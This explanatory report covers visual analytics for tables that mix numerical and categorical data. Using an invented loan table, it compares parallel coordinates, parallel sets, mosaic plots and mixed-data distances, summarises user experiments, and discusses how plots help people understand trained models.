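# Interactive visual analytics for mixed numerical and categorical data, and its use in understanding models

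## What are visual analytics, mixed data and understanding a model?

Visual analytics combines automatic computation, interactive displays and human reasoning to analyse data. A computer counts or groups the data, or fits a formula to it, and displays the result. A person then inspects the result, changes a setting or a selection, and runs the computation again. Analysts use visual analytics on medical records, card payments, climate measurements and network attacks. Researchers also use it on machine-learned models, whose behaviour can be as hard to take in as a large table.

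The term "visual analytics" comes from a US security programme. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security chartered a National Visualization and Analytics Center and asked it for a research agenda, because agencies were collecting data faster than analysts could make sense of it. James Thomas and Kristin Cook edited the resulting agenda, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Illuminating the Path*, in 2005. They defined visual analytics as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces".

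That definition is very broad, and would arguably include someone scrolling through a spreadsheet with a chart in it. In *Visual Analytics*, Keim, Andrienko and colleagues (2008) defined the term more narrowly, as combining automated analysis techniques with interactive visualizations to help people understand, reason and make decisions using very large and complex data sets. This definition requires automated analysis, and is more useful because it distinguishes visual analytics from its two neighbouring fields.

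Visual analytics is related to plain charting, in which the reader has to find every pattern by eye. That works until there is too much to look at. Keim and colleagues give the example of GPS records of movement, which make an unreadable tangle when an analyst simply plots them. So the analyst first queries the database for the places where movement stopped, then runs a clustering algorithm (one that groups similar records) to find the places with frequent stops, and then looks at when those stops fall in the day and the week. The algorithm finds the places, but it takes a person who knows what office hours look like to work out that one is probably an office and another a supermarket. The example is a demonstration by people who build such tools, and they didn't test whether analysts did better with them.

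The other neighbouring field is data mining, the automatic extraction of patterns from raw data. Keim and colleagues argue that full automation works reliably only for problems that people already define and understand well. Almost every algorithm also has parameters that somebody must set, and the right settings are seldom obvious. VisMaster's *Visual Analytics*, a 2010 book from a European research project, describes the alternative as alternating between automated and visual analysis. An analyst who starts with an algorithm uses displays to judge and adjust its results, while one who starts with displays still has to confirm any hunch with an automated analysis.

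The order matters more as the data grow. Ben Shneiderman's well-known 1996 advice to designers was to show an overview first, then let people zoom and filter, then give details on demand. VisMaster objects that an overview of a massive dataset can lose the interesting patterns, so the user doesn't know where to zoom. Its amended version starts with analysis, then shows only the important parts, then lets people zoom.

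### An invented loan table

Suppose a lender has a table of 200 past loan applicants, all of whom received the loan. The lender, applicants and numbers are invented, and the same table serves as the example throughout. Each row, or record, is one applicant, and each column, or attribute, is one thing the lender wrote down: age, income, home (rent or own), job (salaried or self-employed), and outcome (repaid or defaulted).

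| Home and job | Applicants | Defaults | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent, self-employed | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Rent, salaried | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Own, self-employed | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Own, salaried | 80 | 6 | 7.5% |
| All | 200 | 50 | 25% |

Renters defaulted more often than owners (40 of 100 against 10 of 100), and self-employed applicants more often than salaried ones (32 of 60 against 18 of 140). Self-employed renters, in the top row, had a 70% default rate and made up a fifth of the applicants but more than half of the defaults. An analyst can find this only by looking at home and job together.

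Two hundred records is tiny by the standards of the definitions above. The advantage is that anyone can check the arithmetic by hand.

### Numbers, ranks and labels

The loan table is mixed data, meaning it has both quantitative attributes (age and income) and categorical ones (home, job and outcome). The usual account of the difference goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association had spent seven years without agreeing on whether sensations can be measured. In response, Stevens (1946) argued in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how far one can change the numbers without changing what they represent.

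| Scale | Question that makes sense | Harmless changes | Summaries it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (categorical) | Same or different? | Any one-to-one relabelling | Counts, most common value |
| Ordinal | More or less? | Any change that keeps the order | Also median and percentiles |
| Interval | How much more? | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Also mean and standard deviation |
| Ratio | How many times as much? | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Also coefficient of variation |

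The table is based on a test of invariance, which treats a summary as legitimate if harmless changes to the data don't change its meaning. If home is coded as 1 for rent and 2 for own, the average home is 1.5. If it is coded as 7 and 3, the average is 5, even though the applicants are the same, so the average carries no information about them. The most common job, however, is "salaried" under any coding.

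If the lender sorts incomes into low, middle and high bands, the column becomes ordinal. The applicant in the middle of the ranking stays there whatever numbers the bands are given, as long as the numbers keep the order, but the distance from low to middle is undefined. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale in Stevens's classification. Differences between temperatures have meaning, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero is a convention. Income in currency is a ratio scale, so one income can be twice as large as another.

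People who design displays usually combine the interval and ratio scales. Munzner's *Visualization Analysis & Design* uses three types: categorical attributes, which can only be compared for equality; ordinal attributes, which have an order; and quantitative attributes, which support arithmetic. How a computer stores a column does not determine its type. Munzner's course slides *Information Visualization* (2025) list some common confusions. A column of integer codes for the purpose of a payment is categorical, even though it looks numeric, whereas a year may be quantitative or ordinal but never categorical.

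A variable's type also depends on the task. Munzner's example is temperature, which is quantitative for a weather forecaster, ordinal (hot, warm, cold) for someone running a bath, and categorical (above or below freezing) for someone deciding whether to leave the house. The lender could likewise split age into "under 30" and "30 or over", which would simplify some displays but lose the difference between 31 and 65.

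Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that analysts should not follow these types too strictly. They complain that textbooks and statistical software had turned Stevens's scheme into a list of forbidden methods. They also argue that real data often fit none of the four scales (a percentage, for instance, has a minimum and a maximum), and that following the scheme strictly makes researchers reduce good measurements to ranks. They retell a story by the statistician Frederic Lord in which a professor is accused of selling first-year students football shirts with unusually low numbers. Averaging the shirt numbers is a sensible way to test the accusation, even though they are only labels.

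The loan table also has a useful average that Stevens's scheme forbids. If outcome is coded as 0 for repaid and 1 for defaulted, its average is 0.25, which is the default rate and probably the most useful single number in the table. A defender of Stevens can answer that this average is only the count of defaults divided by the number of loans, and his scheme allows counts. But Stevens himself granted that "illegal" statistics on ordinal data often lead to fruitful results, so the types are better treated as a warning than as a strict rule.

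A table of mixed data doesn't establish how to compare numerical differences with categorical ones. For example, it doesn't determine whether two applicants ten years apart in age are further apart overall than two applicants of whom one rents a home and the other owns one. Any tool that draws similar applicants close together therefore needs its own rule for comparing these differences.

### Models, features and predictions

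A trained model is a formula or procedure that uses some attributes of a record to guess another. Its settings come from past records instead of from a programmer. The input attributes are its features, and the guess is its prediction, which may be a score (a 70% chance of default) or a label ("will default").

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe the usual steps in building and using a predictive model. Someone first chooses a target to predict, which is often a proxy for what the organization cares about. For example, the model might predict whether a job applicant will get an offer, as a proxy for whether the applicant is suitable. A training program then fits the model to past records whose outcome is known, and the developers check it. After that, the organization applies the model to new cases.

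The table of default rates is itself about the simplest model one could train on the loan records. Its features are home and job. For a new applicant, it looks up the matching row, returns that row's default rate as a score, and adds the label "will default" if the score is above 50%. Only self-employed renters get that label. The model is right on 166 of the 200 records, compared with 150 for a rule that predicts repayment for everybody. But the model was built from those same records, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well it would predict for a new applicant.

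People can understand a model with four rows without special tools, but models in real use may have hundreds of features or millions of internal settings, with no rows to look up.

"Model" has a second sense in this literature. Andrienko, Keim and colleagues argue in *Viewing Visual Analytics as Model Building* that the main goal of visual analytics is for the analyst to build a mental or formal model of some part of reality. An analyst's understanding of how loans come to default would be one such model. Below, "model" means a trained model unless otherwise stated.

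### Understanding a model

One suggested test of whether a person understands a model is simulatability, which asks whether the person can work out the model's output for a given input. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, prefer a test based on "what if" questions, in which a model is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to a feature will change the output, and can reliably adjust that response. Cheng and colleagues kept the part about prediction and defined a person who understands a model as someone who can see which attributes cause its output and can predict how changes to them would alter it. They wrote quiz questions to measure this understanding. This report uses their definition from here on.

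Being able to work out the effect of a change is a weaker requirement than simulatability. Anyone who can compute every output can also compute the effect of a change, but the reverse is not true. Weld and Bansal illustrate this with a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative by adding up weights for thousands of words. No reader will add up all those weights, but a reader can look up the weight of one word and see how the total would change without it.

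The definition is still demanding, because the effect of a change may depend on the rest of the record. In the four-row loan model, switching a renter from self-employed to salaried lowers the score from 70% to 20% and flips the label. The same switch lowers an owner's score from 20% to 7.5% and leaves the label unchanged. Someone who has learned only that self-employment counts against an applicant knows which way the score moves but will still get some of the labels wrong.

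Weld and Bansal's main case is a medical one. Caruana and colleagues had trained a model to predict a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. It belonged to a family whose score is a sum of separate terms:

y = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the score, β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features, such as age and cancer. A person can plot each of the model's 56 terms separately and read off what it adds to the risk. The plot for age rose steeply after 67, jumped at 86 and dropped for patients over 100, which may reflect how aggressively doctors treat patients at those ages.

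The plot for asthma was alarming because it showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, when any doctor would expect the opposite. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and concluded that asthma patients had probably done better because they typically get fast and aggressive treatment for lung problems. Although the model was highly accurate on its test records, it would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who had not had that care. Because the term was visible, an expert could set it to zero, or add a feature for recent treatment by a lung specialist and retrain the model. This is one anecdote about a model that its makers chose because it was easy to plot, but it is a clear case in which a plot helped people find a problem that the accuracy figure had hidden.

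Whether displays do this for people in general has to be measured, as the field has known from the start. Thomas and Cook wrote in 2005 that usability tests were not enough, and that researchers needed ways to find out whether a tool has real value to analysts. A tool can help an analyst understand the data without helping them understand the model. If the lender's model uses only the home variable, for example, every renter might score 40% and every owner 10%. An analyst with a good display of the 200 records spots the self-employed renters and their 70% default rate, and is right about the data, but would be wrong about the model if they expected it to score those applicants above salaried renters. Evaluating any of these tools therefore means asking both whether it helps people see what is in the data and whether it helps them understand the model.

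## How can numbers and categories share one display?

Most charts show a value by its position along an axis. Positions have an order and distances between them, which suits numbers such as age and income but not categories such as job or home. A designer who puts categories on an axis has to invent an order and a spacing, and readers may mistake these for properties of the data.

### Parallel coordinates

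An ordinary scatterplot has two axes at right angles, so it shows two attributes. A parallel coordinate plot gives each attribute its own vertical axis, arranges the axes side by side, and draws each record as a zigzag line that crosses every axis at that record's value. The modern form dates from the 1980s, although Ge and Hofmann (2020), in *A grammar of graphics framework for generalized parallel coordinate plots*, trace the idea back another century.

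Ages and incomes have different units, so the software first rescales each attribute to run from 0 to 1:

g(x) = (x − min) / (max − min)

Suppose the ages in the loan table range from 20 to 70 and the incomes from 10,000 to 110,000. An applicant aged 30 with an income of 60,000 crosses the age axis at 10/50 = 0.2 and the income axis at 50,000/100,000 = 0.5. If most lines between two neighbouring axes are roughly parallel, the two attributes rise together, but if most cross in an X, one attribute falls as the other rises. The formula is sensitive to extreme values. If one applicant earned 1,010,000, the income of 60,000 would drop to 0.05, and almost everybody's lines would bunch together at the bottom of the income axis.

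Home has no minimum or maximum, so its categories need arbitrary numbers before the formula can be applied. If the lender codes rent as 0 and own as 1, and repaid as 0 and defaulted as 1, only four different lines can run between the home axis and the outcome axis. The software draws all 200 applicants along those four lines, on top of one another. The line for the 10 owners who defaulted looks the same as the line for the 90 who repaid, so an analyst can see that all four combinations occur but not how often each one does.

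With three or more categories, order and spacing become a problem too. Matute and Linsen (2022), in *Evaluating Data-type Heterogeneity in Interactive Visual Analyses with Parallel Axes*, write that categories are traditionally placed at equal distances without regard to order. In their own version, the categories follow the order in which they first appear in the data. If the lender added "retired" as a third job, sorting the file differently could move it from the middle of the axis to the end, which would change the slopes of the lines even though the applicants' data had not changed.

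### Parallel sets and mosaic plots

*Parallel Sets* (Kosara, Bendix and Hauser, 2006) keeps the side-by-side axes but does not draw individual records. The software counts the records in each combination of categories. It then draws a box for each category, sized by the category's share of all records, and a ribbon between two boxes, sized by the share of records that belong to both.

When the loan table is drawn as parallel sets, home is on the left axis and outcome is on the right. The left axis has two boxes of equal height because 100 applicants rent and 100 own. On the right, the "repaid" box takes up 75% of the height and the "defaulted" box 25%. The ribbons to "defaulted" take up 20% of the height for renters (40 of 200 applicants) and 5% for owners (10 of 200). The ribbons to "repaid" take up 30% for renters and 45% for owners. A reader can see at once that renters make up four-fifths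 of the "defaulted" box.

A ribbon's thickness is a share of everybody, which is not the same as a default rate. To get the rate for renters, the reader has to compare the 20% ribbon with the 50% box it leaves, which gives 40%. Kosara and colleagues offer an extra chart inside the boxes for this purpose, which shows the difference

ΔP = P(A | B) − P(A)

where P(A | B) is the share of the records in category B that also belong to A. For default among renters, ΔP is 40% − 25%, or 15 percentage points. Their own example is the *Titanic*, where the crew made up 49.8% of the males aboard but 40.2% of all the people.

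Adding job as a middle axis splits the ribbons further. Self-employed renters form a ribbon that takes up 20% of the height, which divides at the outcome axis into 14% who defaulted and 6% who repaid. The display now shows the 70% default rate, but it also shows seven other combinations of home, job and outcome. Each new attribute multiplies the number of combinations and makes the ribbons cross more. The order of the axes also determines which combinations are easy to see. *Measure-Driven Visual Analytics of Categorical Data* (Dennig, 2024) proposed measures of how readable an arrangement is, so that software can search for a good one.

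As Kosara and colleagues point out, the time needed to redraw the picture depends on the number of categories and not on the number of records, so two million loans would take no longer to draw than 200. The drawback is that the picture no longer shows individual applicants.

A mosaic plot uses the areas of tiles to show the same counts. For the loan table, a vertical cut divides a square into equal halves for renters and owners. Horizontal cuts then divide the renters' half at 40%, the share of renters who are self-employed, and the owners' half at 20%. Vertical cuts divide each of the four resulting tiles by outcome. Of the self-employed renters, 70% defaulted, so the tile for those defaults has an area of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14, which is 28 of 200 applicants.

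If home and job were unrelated, the two horizontal cuts would be at the same height, so the step between 40% and 20% is a sign that renters are more often self-employed. In *MultiCat*, Trye, Apperley and Bainbridge (2024) count this as an advantage of mosaic plots over parallel sets. They also note that mosaic plots scale poorly beyond four attributes, because more than two attributes then have to share a side of the square, and rare combinations shrink to slivers.

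### Newer designs for categories

MultiCat, Trye and colleagues' own design, uses a layout close to a spreadsheet instead of areas and ribbons. Each row shows one combination of categories and a bar for its frequency, with the most frequent combination first. The loan table would have eight rows. Salaried owners who repaid would be at the top with 74 applicants, and self-employed renters who defaulted would be third with 28. All rows are the same height, so rare combinations are as easy to read as common ones.

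A second bar shows how surprising each count is, measured by its Pearson residual, (observed − expected)/√expected. The expected count assumes that the attributes are independent. Of the 200 applicants, half rent, 30% are self-employed and 25% defaulted, so the expected number of self-employed renters who defaulted is 200 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 7.5. The actual count is 28, which gives a residual of about +7.5, by far the largest in the table.

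Trye and colleagues tested MultiCat on six people with a background in computer science, who answered seven questions about each of two datasets. They got between 9 and 13 of the 14 answers right and gave the tool top marks in a questionnaire. They did worst on conditional probabilities, such as the probability that a person aboard the *Titanic* was in first class, given that the person was female. The most common mistake on such questions was to select the people who met both conditions and read off their share of the whole dataset. On the loan table, this mistake would give a default rate among renters of 20% instead of 40%. The study was meant to find faults in the interface, and the team then fixed several of them. No participant used a rival display, so the claim that MultiCat is easier to read than parallel sets or mosaic plots is supported only by argument.

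Hi-D maps are closer to the mosaic plot. *Hi-D Maps* (Reza and Watson, 2019) starts from a regular polygon with one side for each attribute, and cuts it with lines parallel to the side whose attribute is being split. The angle of a cut therefore shows which attribute is being split, whereas a mosaic plot has only two directions for all attributes. With home, job and outcome, the polygon would be a triangle cut into eight pieces. Each piece also holds countable "marbles", one for each percent of the total area, so the piece for self-employed renters who defaulted would hold 14.

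Reza and Watson did not test Hi-D maps on users and left that to future work. They say the design is unsuitable for numerical data and fails at about 30 attributes, when the polygon looks like a circle. Small pieces would probably become a problem much sooner. Ten attributes with two categories each have 1,024 possible combinations, and 200 loans can fill at most 200 of them.

### Matrices of pairwise plots

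None of these categorical displays has a natural place for age or income. One old solution is to draw a small chart for every pair of attributes, arrange the charts in a grid, and choose each chart's type based on the types of its two attributes. Two quantitative attributes get a scatterplot, two categorical ones get a grid of counts shaded by size, and a mixed pair gets bars that show, for instance, the average income of renters and of owners. The loan table's five attributes form ten pairs, which produce one scatterplot, three grids of counts and six bar charts.

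Each chart is familiar and nobody has to convert anything. But a pattern that involves three attributes may not appear in any of them, and Trye and colleagues set aside one such design, GPLOM, because it explicitly shows only pairwise relationships. In the loan table, for example, the charts for home, job and outcome would show that 40 renters and 10 owners defaulted, that 32 self-employed and 18 salaried applicants defaulted, and that 40 applicants are both renters and self-employed. Those counts don't determine the default rate of self-employed renters. Other tables with the same pairwise counts have rates for that group anywhere from 55% (22 of 40) to 80% (32 of 40). In the 80% table, no self-employed owner defaults. An analyst with only the pairwise charts can't tell these tables apart.

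### Turning categories into numbers

A designer who wants to show all the attributes in one picture has three options. The easiest is to convert the categories to numbers and draw everything as parallel coordinates. As already described, equally spaced numbers invent distances between categories, and the lines don't show how many records they represent. Kovalerchuk and McCoy (2022), in *Explainable Mixed Data Representation and Lossless Visualization Toolkit for Knowledge Discovery*, point out that these numbers also cause problems outside the display, because any algorithm that compares records by distance will treat the invented distances as real.

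Multiple correspondence analysis is a more careful way to choose the numbers. It places categories close together if they tend to occur with the same other categories. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *cGAP*, set out the steps for a close relative, homogeneity analysis, which in one dimension go as follows:

1. Give every record a starting score.
2. Give each category the average score of the records in it.
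3. Give each record the average score of its own categories.
4. Shift and rescale the records' scores so that they have mean 0 and variance 1, and return to step 2 until the scores stop changing.

The rescaling is necessary because giving everything a score of zero would otherwise be a perfect and useless solution. For home, job and outcome in the loan table, the categories end up at about these scores:

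| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Defaulted | 1.4 |
| Self-employed | 1.1 |
| Rent | 0.7 |
| Repaid | −0.5 |
| Salaried | −0.5 |
| Own | −0.7 |

The spacing now has a meaning, with default, self-employment and renting on the same side because they tend to occur together. But if each axis then runs from 0 to 1 like the others, its two categories return to the two ends and the reader gains nothing. The method can only help an axis with three or more categories.

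Even there, it can make categories hard to tell apart. In one of Matute and Linsen's datasets, it put two of four jobs, physician and banker, at nearly the same point. The two jobs probably had similar profiles on the other attributes, in which case the method worked as intended, but a reader then has trouble distinguishing them or selecting just one. The scores also depend on which other attributes are included, and they don't show how many records a category holds.

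Chen and colleagues use the scores for colour instead of position. They compute three scores for each category and use them as the amounts of red, green and blue when colouring that category's cells in the original data table. Categories that tend to appear alongside the same other categories get similar colours, and readers can still trace every cell to a record. In one example, the data came from 15 students who had sorted 35 animals into groups of their own choosing. The evidence consists of worked examples like this one, and Chen and colleagues leave colours that suit colour-blind readers to future work.

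### Cutting numbers into bins

The opposite conversion cuts each quantitative attribute into ranges, or bins, and draws all the attributes as parallel sets. The thickness of each ribbon then shows how many records it contains, but differences within a bin disappear, as do extreme values. If defaults become common below an income of 18,000 and the lowest bin runs from 10,000 to 30,000, the display will show a mildly raised default rate for the whole bin but not the threshold.

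Kovalerchuk and McCoy give an example of how bins distort ratios. They divide a scale from 0 to 100 at 50 and 70 and number the bins 1, 2 and 3. The values 10, 60 and 100 then become 1, 2 and 3, so the largest value is now three times the smallest instead of ten times.

Someone also has to decide where to divide the values into bins and how tall to draw each bin's box. The height can show either the range of values in the bin or the number of records, and it may mislead readers about whichever one it doesn't show. Analysts can adjust the bins, but people tend to keep the ones they are given. In Matute and Linsen's experiment, eight of the 15 people who used parallel sets never changed the number of bins in the six tasks that left them to decide what counted as, for example, a high wage.

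### Keeping both forms

The remaining option is to draw quantitative attributes as axes with lines and categorical ones as boxes. The simplest version puts two displays side by side, with parallel coordinates for age and income and parallel sets for home, job and outcome. No attribute loses information, but the reader has to look back and forth, and can see a relationship between income and home only by selecting records in one display and seeing them highlighted in the other.

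Joined versions put both forms on one row of axes, so the designer has to decide how a line should enter a box. In Ge and Hofmann's design, each record keeps its own line. The software spreads all 100 renters evenly through the "rent" box instead of sending them through one point. Their positions inside the box carry no data, so the software can order them to minimize crossings. If income is the axis to the left, it sorts the renters by income. If age is the axis to the right, the lines on that side will cross, because one box can't follow two orders. *Gatherplots* (2017) proposes a similar design, which can put gender on one axis and height on the next.

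Ge and Hofmann demonstrate the benefit with seven pathologists who judged the same 118 tissue slides for cancer. With one axis per pathologist and one line per slide, the plot shows that all seven agreed on about 37.5% of the slides. The disagreements on the rest followed a pattern. When the axes were ordered from the pathologist who diagnosed cancer least often to the one who diagnosed it most often, a slide was generally more likely to get that diagnosis further along the row. The design has trouble with many categories, and Ge and Hofmann concede that their plot of the *Titanic* passengers becomes an incomprehensible mess towards one side. They address this by letting lines change order inside a box, which tidies the space between the axes but makes a single record harder to follow.

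Matute and Linsen join the forms differently, by inserting a strip for each category between a quantitative axis and a categorical one. Lines run from the quantitative axis to the strip, which shows how the values in that category are distributed, and a ribbon connects the strip to the category's box. The strips are a third as tall as the boxes, a proportion the designers chose by trial.

### What experiments have found

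Designers have proposed far more of these displays than anyone has tested. Johansson and Forsell (2015) surveyed the variants of parallel coordinates and found that few of the many publications reported user evaluations. Two later experiments dealt directly with mixed data.

In *Parallel Bubbles*, Tuor, Evéquoz and Lalanne (2018) tested whether it helps to show how many records each category holds. They compared plain parallel coordinates, parallel sets, and their own compromise, which adds to each category's point a circle whose area is proportional to the number of records. They recruited 367 people online and analysed results from the 241 who did well enough on a tutorial, 76 to 87 per display. Each person saw only one type of display, with nearly 500 records on one quantitative and one categorical axis. They could not rearrange it.

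People who were asked which of four categories was the most common were wrong 54% of the time with parallel coordinates, 40% with bubbles and 20% with parallel sets. All three differences were statistically significant. Guessing would have been wrong 75% of the time. Tuor and colleagues suggest that people made fewer errors with parallel sets than with bubbles because people judge lengths more accurately than areas.

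The displays did not differ significantly on the other two tasks. People estimated a category's share of the records to within roughly 4 percentage points with every display. When judging how strongly the two attributes were related, they were wrong 41% of the time with parallel coordinates, which the researchers had expected to do best, 37% with bubbles and 31% with parallel sets. So drawing the frequencies helped clearly with one of the two questions about frequency, among people who had already shown that they could read the display.

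Matute and Linsen used richer data and let people interact with it. They randomly assigned 75 participants to five displays, 15 to each. The two main datasets were invented surveys based on science fiction, each with four quantitative and four categorical attributes. After a tutorial, each participant answered nine multiple-choice questions about conditional probability. Three were exact, such as which disease people over 50 are most likely to have. Four were partly vague, such as one about "sedentary" people from a certain planet, and two were entirely vague.

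The percentages of correct answers below are calculated from Matute and Linsen's published odds ratios and the number of answers to each kind of question.

| Display | Exact | Partly vague | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forms, joined | 96% | 40% | 73% |
| Both forms, side by side | 91% | 60% | 57% |
| Parallel sets, numbers in bins | 91% | 63% | 57% |
| Parallel coordinates, categories equally spaced | 67% | 57% | 70% |
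| Parallel coordinates, categories placed by correspondence analysis | 36% | 45% | 63% |

On the exact questions, people did much worse with the displays that turned categories into numbers. With the two displays that kept both forms, they gave 84 right answers and 6 wrong ones, odds of 14 to 1. With the two that turned categories into numbers, they gave 46 right and 44 wrong, odds of about 1.05 to 1, so the odds ratio is 13.4. Matute and Linsen give that figure in their discussion, but their results table mislabels 9.8 as the ratio for this comparison. Their text describes 9.8 as the ratio for parallel sets against the numerical displays, and the counts confirm this. Correspondence analysis, the more sophisticated way to choose the numbers, did worse than equal spacing.

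The gap vanished on the other questions. When the wording was partly vague, people answered 50% of the questions correctly with the displays that kept both forms and 51% with the numerical ones. When it was wholly vague, they answered 65% and 67% correctly. Matute and Linsen's own joined display had the lowest accuracy on the partly vague questions, significantly lower than the side-by-side version.

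The reason may be that the answers were certain, rather than that the wording was vague. People did interpret the questions differently, and their lower limit for a "high" wage ranged from 122 to 272. But both of the wholly vague questions also had answers that were true of every matching record. For instance, all the miners with suspiciously high wages lived on one planet, so every highlighted line ends at the same point, and it doesn't matter that the display hides how many lines there are. Among people over 50, by contrast, 65% had one disease, 20% another and 15% a third. Parallel coordinates show lines to all three diseases, but not how many go to each. The experiment can't separate the two effects, but certainty fits the way the display works better than vagueness does.

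People answered fastest with the displays that kept both forms throughout. Counting only correct answers, people using them averaged 52 seconds on exact questions, compared with 73 for parallel sets and 87 for the numerical displays. In the same order, the averages were 70, 133 and 106 seconds on partly vague questions, and 92, 146 and 134 on vague ones. Parallel sets were slow even though 12 of the 15 people who used them had experience with this kind of data, compared with 8 to 10 in the other groups.

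Matute and Linsen tested each display with only fifteen people and used a significance level of 0.1 rather than the usual 0.05. Their accuracy tests also appear to treat each person's several answers as if they came from different people, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The gap on exact questions is wide enough to be credible despite these problems, but the ranking of the displays on the other six questions is uncertain.

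Matute and Linsen recommend against converting mixed data to a single type unless nearly all the attributes are already of one type. Their results support not turning categories into numbers when the task is reading rates off a mixed table. The case against binning numbers into categories is weaker, since parallel sets were slower but about as accurate. None of the nine questions was about how two quantitative attributes vary together, which is what parallel coordinates show best and what binning is most likely to obscure.

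## What happens when many attributes are flattened into two dimensions?

Parallel coordinates, mosaic plots and similar displays need more space for each added attribute, so they become hard to read when a table has 30 attributes. A projection draws each record as one point on a plane, however many attributes it has. If the method works, similar records lie close together, and a reader can see groups and outliers without studying the columns one by one.

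Some projection methods calculate a distance between every pair of records, then look for an arrangement of points that reproduces those distances. Others use a formula to turn each record's values directly into a position. Two coordinates can't preserve everything in 30 columns, so every method discards some information, and a reader who doesn't know what it discards can easily misread the picture.

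### Distances between mixed records

A distance for mixed data has to combine differences in years, in currency and in labels. Gower (1971), in *A General Coefficient of Similarity and Some of Its Properties*, did this by comparing two records one attribute at a time and averaging the results. Gower's formula measures similarity, but analysts often use the matching distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. With equal weights, as in *Statistical Jump Model for Mixed-Type Data with Missing Data Imputation* (2024), the distance between records i and j is

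d(i, j) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_P) / P

where P is the number of attributes. For a quantitative attribute, the term is the difference between the two values divided by the attribute's range, |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (max − min). For a categorical attribute, it is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't.

In the loan table, ages span 50 years and incomes span 100,000. The calculation below leaves out the outcome so the lender can check afterwards whether similar applicants had similar outcomes.

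| Attribute | First applicant | Second applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 30 | 50 | 20/50 = 0.4 |
| Income | 40,000 | 60,000 | 20,000/100,000 = 0.2 |
| Home | Rent | Rent | 0 |
| Job | Salaried | Self-employed | 1 |
| Average | | | 1.6/4 = 0.4 |

Under the formula, a ten-year age difference counts as 0.2 and a different kind of home counts as 1, so renting instead of owning makes as much difference as the whole gap between the youngest and the oldest applicant. The lender may not consider these differences equally important. Gower's paper allows a different weight for each attribute, but says that it is hard to choose the weights rationally and that taxonomists, who were early users, disagreed about whether to use weights at all.

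Dividing by the range makes the distance sensitive to extreme values, and it has the same effect on the axes of parallel coordinates. Gower preferred the range to the standard deviation partly because it was easier to calculate, which matters less now than it did in 1971.

If a value is missing, the formula also averages over the attributes that both records have. It can ignore a trait that both records lack. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) gives the example of breast cancer. Two people who have it are alike in an important way, but a teenage boy and an elderly woman might both not have it.

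### Why categories can count for too much

Job accounts for 1 of the 1.6 units of difference between the two applicants, or 62.5%. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm* explains that Gower's distance tends to give categories much more weight because a categorical difference is always 0 or 1, while most numerical differences fall in between. Two applicants picked at random from the loan table differ in home about half the time, so home adds 0.50 on average, and job adds 0.42. Age would add about 0.33 if ages were spread evenly from 20 to 70, and less if most applicants were near the middle of that range.

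The usual way of converting categories to numbers makes this worse. Many algorithms accept only numbers, so analysts give each category its own column, with a 1 for records in that category and a 0 for the rest. Job becomes two columns, "salaried" and "self-employed", so applicants with different jobs differ in both. How this affects the two applicants depends on how the algorithm combines the columns.

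| Method | Age | Income | Job | Job's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gower's distance | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 0/1 columns, adding the differences | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 77% |
| 0/1 columns, adding the squared differences | 0.16 | 0.04 | 2 | 91% |

The last row is the main concern because straight-line distance adds squared differences. Squaring shrinks the fractional differences in age and income but leaves a difference of 1 unchanged.

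Dividing every column by its standard deviation, a common remedy for columns in different units, doesn't solve the problem. A 0/1 column for a category that holds 1% of the records has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the step from 0 to 1 becomes about ten standard deviations. Few differences in age would be nearly that large. Two records could end up far apart mainly because one has an unusual job.

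*Unbiased mixed variables distance* (2024) shows that several common ways of scaling numerical and categorical attributes bias the overall distance in favour of some attributes. It proposes a general formula in which an attribute's type and scale don't affect how much it contributes. Giving every attribute the same influence is still a choice of weights. It seems a sensible default for an analyst who knows nothing about the columns, but a lender who already knows that job matters more than age would want job to contribute more to the distance.

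### From distances to points

Multidimensional scaling is the most direct way to turn a table of distances into a picture. The software places one point for each record, measures the mismatch between the distances on the plane and those in the table, and moves the points to reduce it. One common measure of the mismatch, called stress, is

stress = Σ(δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σδᵢⱼ²

where δᵢⱼ is the distance in the table, dᵢⱼ is the distance on the plane, and the sums run over all pairs. A stress of 0 means that the picture reproduces every distance exactly.

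Even two categorical attributes can produce distances that no flat picture can reproduce. Suppose the lender measures the distance between applicants by counting how many of two attributes, home and job, differ. Salaried renters and self-employed owners differ in both, so they should be 2 apart. Salaried owners differ from each of these groups in one attribute, so they must be placed exactly halfway between them. Self-employed renters also differ from each in one attribute, so they must be placed at the same point, although they should be 2 away from salaried owners.

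Gower's paper gets around this by using the square root of the distance. The four groups should then be 1 apart if they differ in one attribute and 1.41 apart if they differ in both, which are the side and diagonal of a square. Gower proved that, as long as no values are missing, some arrangement of points always matches the square roots, but it may need many dimensions. If the lender adds outcome as a third attribute, the eight combinations become the corners of a cube, which must be flattened to fit on a plane. Viewed along the outcome axis, for example, each group that defaulted would lie on top of the matching group that repaid.

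*The Categorical Data Map* (Dennig, Joos and colleagues, 2024) applies multidimensional scaling to tables that contain only categories. The basic distance between two records is the number of attributes on which they differ. Identical records would land on the same point, so the software draws one symbol for each combination of categories and makes it larger when more records share it. For example, it draws 24 symbols to represent the 2,201 people aboard the *Titanic*.

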